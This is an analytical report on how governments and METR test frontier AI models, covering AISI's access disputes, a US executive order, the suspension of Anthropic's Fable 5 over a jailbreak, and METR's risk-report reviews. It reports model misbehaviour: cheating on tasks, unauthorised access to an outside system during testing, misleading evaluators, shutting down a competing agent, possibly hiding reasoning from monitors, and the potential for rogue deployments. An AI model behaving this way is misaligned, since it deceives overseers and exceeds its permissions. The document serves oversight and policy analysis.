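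OpenAI itself vouches for the changes to GPT-6 Astra. It bases its claim that the model is harder to jailbreak partly on a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", and it checks that attacks found in earlier testing no longer work. This description confirms that outsiders' findings led to fixes, but it doesn't separate AISI's contribution from anyone else's. To establish AISI's effect, a reader would need to know which weakness AISI reported, what OpenAI changed in response, and whether the attack failed when AISI retried it.

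Even a successful fix may not last. DSIT acknowledged that testers could still bypass every system in some way. In February 2026, two months after the government announced the 40-fold improvement, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Losing access

AISI's dependence on goodwill became clear on September 1, 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI the model to test. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

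AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the loss in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* both cite that report. The request reportedly came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", because the developers were American companies. Mint also reported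 that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before its partners received the models.

The request, as reported, concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban. It could therefore be consistent with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, if US agencies had tested that model first. But AISI cannot make the developer wait, so if the US review ends shortly before the launch, AISI may have only a few days to test the model before release, or none.

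OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to ITPro's request for confirmation before it published its report, and British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. In October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list every model. He said "the conversations we've had" with the US government made him confident that this would continue. In November, OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6.2 Astra before release, which was the clearest sign of recovery. This shows that OpenAI's cooperation had survived the dispute, but not whether Anthropic's had. Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

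### The debate over legal powers

One response would be to give the British government powers of its own. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first.

Burnham wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that one of the compact's four guardrails would be that "independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks". Under others, people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Such an agreement could make access for testers a normal expectation in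 many countries. As Burnham described it, though, the guardrail doesn't specify who would choose the experts or what would happen if a developer refused to admit them.

The government is legislating more quickly on defence against cyber attacks. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures could reduce the damage a capable model causes, but they would not give AISI a right to test the model.

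Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, argued on December 5 that regulation would lag behind the technology and that people should not "wait to be compelled". She urged developers to open their laboratories to testing, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Voluntary access is faster to arrange than a new law and has already given AISI access to models with their safeguards disabled. But the events of September showed that a developer's willingness may not be enough if its government objects.

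Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, proposed making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. This could put real pressure on OpenAI over a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which it wants to sell widely. It would have put little pressure on Anthropic over Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering the model only to a set of US organisations and had no British sales to lose.

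## The US voluntary review and the suspension of Anthropic's models

American testers also rely on agreements with developers, but they work for a government that can also compel developers by law. In June 2026 it announced a voluntary review of the most capable AI models. Ten days later it used export law against Anthropic, which then took two models offline for all customers worldwide.

### CAISI's agreements

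The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the US government. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after release and work with them on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding.

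CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners on May 5, 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies may take part. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

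Outsiders see little of this work. NIST gave the total but did not name the models, report the results or identify any changes developers had made in response. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. By contrast, AISI published its Zero Energy results with the models' names, success rates and costs.

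In October 2026, CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), joined two security agencies in publishing guidance on AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov, its ten voluntary practices include confirming containment before an agent resumes work and notifying the government. Developers may find the guidance useful, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular model performed.

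### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump had resisted new rules for AI developers, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview changed the debate in April 2026 by finding thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft order would have made government vetting mandatory, and that a later one would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump abandoned a draft in May and on June 2 signed a voluntary version with a 30-day limit.

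Section 3 of the order, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the review. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up, in consultation with NIST and White House officials. It works as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, or secret tests, of a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
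2. The director of the NSA sets the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, including the head of CISA, but has the final decision.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners.
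5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners use the model early, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The fourth step gives the government access to a model before anyone else outside the company, including the selected customers who get it before the public. The section contains no standard that the model or its safeguards must meet, and no procedure for a model that does badly. Nothing in the section would stop a developer from releasing a model the day after officials concluded it was dangerous.

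The NSA's threshold also serves a different purpose from a developer's capability threshold. Crossing it gives the government grounds to start a review, but does not by itself commit the developer to stronger safeguards or a halt. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The order also does not direct anyone to judge whether the developers' own thresholds are in the right place, or whether the companies have kept to their policies.

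In July, the Congressional Research Service described three ways a voluntary review could miss dangerous models: a major developer could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or the time allowed could be too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that a government store of sensitive details about models would be an attractive target for attackers.

Section 3 of the order ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under that section. But in section 5, Trump left intact every power that agencies already had by law. The Commerce Department therefore did not contradict the order when it soon imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

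### The unpublished framework

On Monday, August 3, the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmarking process secret but not the framework. A White House official defended keeping both private: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

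Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about a meeting with companies the next day. They told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework covers models that are closed (outsiders cannot download them), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Several agencies would share the review and keep models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better picture of what customers will get but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems.

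Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the framework would address the risk from internal use, which most reviews overlook even though a company may use a powerful model for months before anyone else gets it. But the wording is ambiguous and could refer to government employees.

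The framework's exclusion of open models leaves a large gap. Leading open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests, so within a year people could freely download an unreviewed open model with the same abilities as a closed model the government had reviewed. American officials could not expect Chinese developers to volunteer anyway, but they have also given up the chance to test American companies' open models under the framework. Nolan reports that some smaller developers also fear a commercial disadvantage, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

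Others objected to the secrecy itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge so people could see and question its work.

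Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published ones, and a list of the abilities that most worry the NSA might help an attacker. The case for keeping the rest of the framework secret is much weaker. Publishing how officials protect a company's model, or how they choose trusted partners, would reveal little sensitive information, and rivals of the chosen companies have a legitimate interest in knowing.

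The White House still had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News (2026), and there is little evidence of how it works in practice. The reported request to hold models back from AISI concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which ITPro says the companies launched on September 22. The US official who defended that request called it standing policy, so reviews seem to have become routine. The official did not say what the reviews had found or whether any developer had changed a model because of them. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a separate voluntary accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats as a move towards lighter regulation.

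### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, one week after Trump signed the order. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to the trusted organisations in its Project Glasswing, which use it to find weaknesses in their own defences.

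According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, US officials, AISI and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

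At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick saying it would now need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

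Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details, but it understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the worry arose because researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

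Anthropic did not deny that the technique worked, but it argued that an attacker would gain almost nothing from it. Its tests showed that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and it believed that Amazon's researchers had bypassed only this extra blocking and had not obtained anything dangerous. It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release a new one, because nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

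More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that Sunday asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days offline.

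Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the licence requirement. In their Reuters report on his letter, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

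Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises. It promised to give government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the evaluators, provide substantial computing power for government testing, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It said some of these continued earlier work. Even so, after June 30 Anthropic had more reason to keep such promises than the executive order alone had given it.

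### OpenAI's limited release

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 organisations, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports. The government would approve customers case by case. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the government reasoned that intelligence agencies could look for threats before criminals and hostile governments got hold of the model.

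OpenAI stated in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that Sol, the strongest version of GPT‑5.6, did not reach Critical, the company's highest risk threshold for cybersecurity. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI still favoured a phased release because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. But its framework did not require the government to approve each customer, and the company objected to making that process "the long-term default".

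The White House cleared the full launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI scheduled the release for July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. The government did not say publicly which result had satisfied it, so the next developer could not tell what it would have to show.

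### A necessary safeguard or arbitrary pressure

The main argument for the suspension is the danger of the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards restricted. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities, and Anthropic had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people. If Amazon's technique had given users access to those abilities, even a few days of delay could have given a foreign intelligence service time to use them. A mistaken suspension causes financial losses and damages goodwill, but the government can reverse it. Officials may also have had intelligence that they could not share. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), is sceptical of the suspension's legal basis but accepts that the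 worry about foreign military intelligence had some support in the public record.

Accounts conflict on the important question of whether the technique gave attackers anything new. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, describes a concern that the bypass could be used to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits. Anthropic says the examples it first reviewed were minor and already known. Its comparison with eight other models is good evidence for its position because other testers could repeat it, but Anthropic had a strong interest in the outcome.

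CAISI could have provided a more independent answer. Its researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly made the suspension necessary. But the company under review announced this assessment in a blog post, without including the tests or results behind it.

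Export law was also a poor fit for a concern about jailbreaks, because the licence requirement depended on a user's nationality. On paper, an American criminal could keep using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer at an American company could not. Lutnick relied partly on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this provision before.

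Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Customers use Fable 5 remotely and never receive the model. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, had already sued to overturn the order when Lutnick withdrew it.

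Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that giving officials a say in choosing trusted partners could expose companies in conflict with the administration to "potential weaponization". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, and argues that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing the threat, the remedy and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness.

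The evidence of retaliation is circumstantial, and the limits on GPT-5.6 weaken it, since OpenAI also had to delay its launch. However, the government treated OpenAI more gently. It sent OpenAI a request before release, but sent Anthropic an order, with the threat of prosecution, three days after release. Based on public information, a short pause to examine Amazon's report looks defensible. A nineteen-day suspension is harder to justify if eight other models could do the same thing, and outsiders could not check whether the government had a better reason because of the secrecy.

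Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June. But someone would still have to decide what score justifies suspending a model.

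### Why companies cooperate

OpenAI called its limited preview part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this voluntary arrangement with the order to Anthropic. But that order makes it hard to see OpenAI's agreement as purely voluntary. Anthropic's models had been offline for nearly two weeks when Axios reported the request to OpenAI, and Lutnick had just shown that he was willing to use export law against a developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that agreeing was the best way to get a wide release soon, according to The Information. Employees could understand without being told that refusing might lead to export controls.

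Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) had warned that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Lutnick's wording also made it less clear that the review was voluntary. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, although Trump had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any requirement for approval.

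This makes American cooperation weaker evidence for voluntary review. AISI cannot punish OpenAI for refusing to let it test a model. When OpenAI lets US agencies test the same model, it may be acting out of goodwill, a wish for useful findings, fear of a licence requirement, or some mixture. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024, long before the suspension, so fear cannot be the whole explanation. But a country whose government lacks powers comparable to the US government's, or has no leading developers to use them on, should not assume that copying the agreements would get it the same access.

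Coercion can also make people less candid. Amazon's researchers reported a flaw, the report reached the government, and a model used by hundreds of millions of people became unavailable within days. A researcher who finds another flaw may hesitate to report it, especially if their employer sells the model or depends on it. Anthropic has tried to keep reports coming by opening a programme for outside researchers and promising to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, but it is unclear whether that will be enough.

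Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's control over access to the models a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. Their concern outlasted the suspension because Lutnick had kept the option of cutting off access again.

Both companies say they would prefer binding rules to this mixture of requests and threats. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI had gone further on the day Trump signed the order, calling for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release and for independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that commercial interest plays a part, since large companies can afford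 mandatory reviews more easily than smaller rivals.

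## METR's reviews of company risk reports

The public knows little about how American officials judge AI models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has no public authority, but it publishes its verdicts on Anthropic's models and explains how it reached them. A government agency could follow much of the same procedure.

METR reviews risk reports, in which a developer uses evidence to argue that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic published a trial version in October 2025 and now writes these reports under its safety framework. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

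### How a review works

The appendices to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which deals with Claude Opus 4.6, give enough detail to reconstruct the steps:

1. Anthropic gives a small METR team the unredacted report and shows what it intends to withhold from the public. It adds an internal review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. For the pilot, it also shared sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind its ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.
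2. METR asks for what is missing. In the pilot, it sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide relevant abilities. It then asked for more detail in five areas, including whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. For Opus 4.6, it raised more than two dozen points.
3. METR compares the company's answers with what employees believe. It tried this in the pilot, when Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.
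4. METR grades each of the company's claims on its reasoning and its information, and states whether it agrees. An objection is "critical" if it probably affects the report's main conclusion, "significant" if it adds real doubt without going that far, and otherwise "minor".
5. Anthropic reads the draft review, replies and revises its report. METR then revises the review.
6. Anthropic checks the review for confidential information before METR publishes it.

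The pilot took about ten weeks, and the Opus 4.6 review took three. METR received the Opus 4.6 report on February 11, 2026, returned a draft review on February 25, got a revised report on March 3 and submitted its final text the next day. METR could not check everything. In the pilot, for example, it had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing effort behind its models had grown.

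Revising a risk report during the review improves it, but can also hide how weak the original was. METR therefore published two reviews for Opus 4.6, one of the original report and one of the revised version, and METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first. In the second review, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections after Anthropic's changes.

METR judges redactions separately. It considers how much Anthropic removed, whether the stated reasons are sound, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighs the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text is relevant to any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic made five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. METR generally accepted all five, but thought that one label should mention operational security as well as public safety, and that Anthropic could release part of another passage with little harm. Readers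 can at least learn why a passage is missing and whether METR's verdict depends on it.

However, a company that wanted less scrutiny of its redactions could leave sensitive facts out of its report. Anthropic told METR things in private messages that never appeared in the report, and METR did not review whether the public should have had them, though it tried to mark where they influenced its opinions.

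### The pilot review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Their three main claims about Opus 4 were that it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the conclusion and the first claim, and mostly agreed with the other two claims.

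METR's main disagreement concerned Opus 4's written reasoning, which Anthropic's staff and monitoring software read for signs of bad intentions. METR thought the model might have such intentions without writing them down, especially if its training had discouraged it from doing so. Anthropic had indicated on the checklist that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

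This is good evidence that follow-up questions are worth asking. Anthropic had no obvious reason to mislead METR in a checklist that its own employees could read, yet its first answer was probably wrong. Between METR's earlier review and the published one, significant objections fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

### Claude Opus 4.6

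Anthropic again claimed a "very low but not negligible" risk for Opus 4.6, and METR again agreed. But METR was now "uncertain" about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests use invented scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so the tests might have missed something worse. In METR's own tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, but METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

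METR softened some objections after Anthropic privately gave it more information. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded power-seeking, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had then done a basic check of those by hand, so METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more likely to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

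METR was more confident in its verdict because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic later found an incident that neither organisation had known about, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant ones, and that the company noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The incident happened in testing, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. However, a lack of known incidents is less reassuring when the search for them may have missed some. METR had recommended in the pilot review that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

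### One argument, from claim to objection

Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 depended partly on showing that the model was not capable enough to carry out ambitious sabotage while the company was monitoring it. The argument ran roughly as follows:

- **Claim:** Sabotage on that scale would require long, complex plans, and Opus 4.6 has limited ability to carry them out.
- **Evidence:** In an internal survey, none of 16 employees believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.
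- **Inference:** A model that cannot do a junior researcher's job probably cannot manage the sabotage either.

METR pointed out that the original answers were quite different. According to Anthropic's documentation for the model, three of the 16 had called such a replacement likely, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but they may also have felt pressure to give the answer their employer preferred. METR could not tell how much this mattered without a fuller account of the follow-up. If Anthropic questioned only those five, the process could only lower the count.

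Even an unaltered result of 0 out of 16 would be fairly weak evidence. If the 16 were a random sample of a large staff, about one in six employees could still believe the opposite, at the usual 95% confidence level. Employees' opinions also can't replace a measurement, and METR did not think that a small survey would reliably catch a dangerous ability as it emerged.

METR also objected to the first step because Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities sabotage would require, and a test can't rule out an unspecified ability. METR dropped this objection after Anthropic revised the report in March, but kept its objection to the survey. It rated the misleading "0 of 16" as a minor issue in itself, but the lack of a convincing upper limit on the model's abilities was one of its two major disagreements.

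### Automated research

The next review, published in May 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but called the report's evidence "inadequate" to establish it.

The main problem was again a staff survey. METR criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that in earlier research it had found it hard to get well-calibrated responses to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR separately objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

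METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. A reviewer without its own testing programme would have had much less evidence.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the section, and its second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), took the expected changes into account. It still criticised the survey and the failure to consider partial automation. Neither review covered the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, so METR's verdict was already out of date for Anthropic's strongest model.

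### The Frontier Risk Report

In May, METR also published a broader assessment of the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part between February 16 and March 16. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four. It designed the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

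METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. For means, it drew on tests such as one in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents could complete versions of this test that would take people weeks, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). For motive, METR rated incidents by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its user's instructions and how deceptive it had been.

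METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard for a company to shut down. It expected that within months such deployments would be substantially harder to shut down, and it planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which gave METR more freedom than in its earlier work. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR listed these omissions among the effects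 of needing good relations with the companies, though leaving out such claims is a reasonable standard for any reviewer.

### Low risk, inadequate evidence

On August 14, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in a new report covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. In controlled tests, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent, according to @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026).

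Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating with eight claims. The main ones are that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from much of what remains. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, or that their abilities change suddenly as it trains larger ones.

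METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had rated it. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Both can be true because a misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable enough. METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

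Suppose, using invented numbers, that nobody can tell whether the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned is 1% or 20%. If a misaligned model would have only a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is between 0.001% and 0.02%. A reviewer could call both figures low without knowing which is right. If a more capable misaligned model would have a 10% chance, the range becomes 0.1% to 2%, and the uncertainty about misalignment matters much more.

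METR's agreement is therefore little evidence about the next model. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only the public report would probably have been too confident.

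Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

On October 15, five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but kept the right to make narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

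### Deeper access and heavier redactions

A separate METR investigation, begun before those terms took effect, showed how much a company may want to redact once a reviewer sees its most sensitive data. From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had internal benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. This was far better evidence than a survey of 16 employees.

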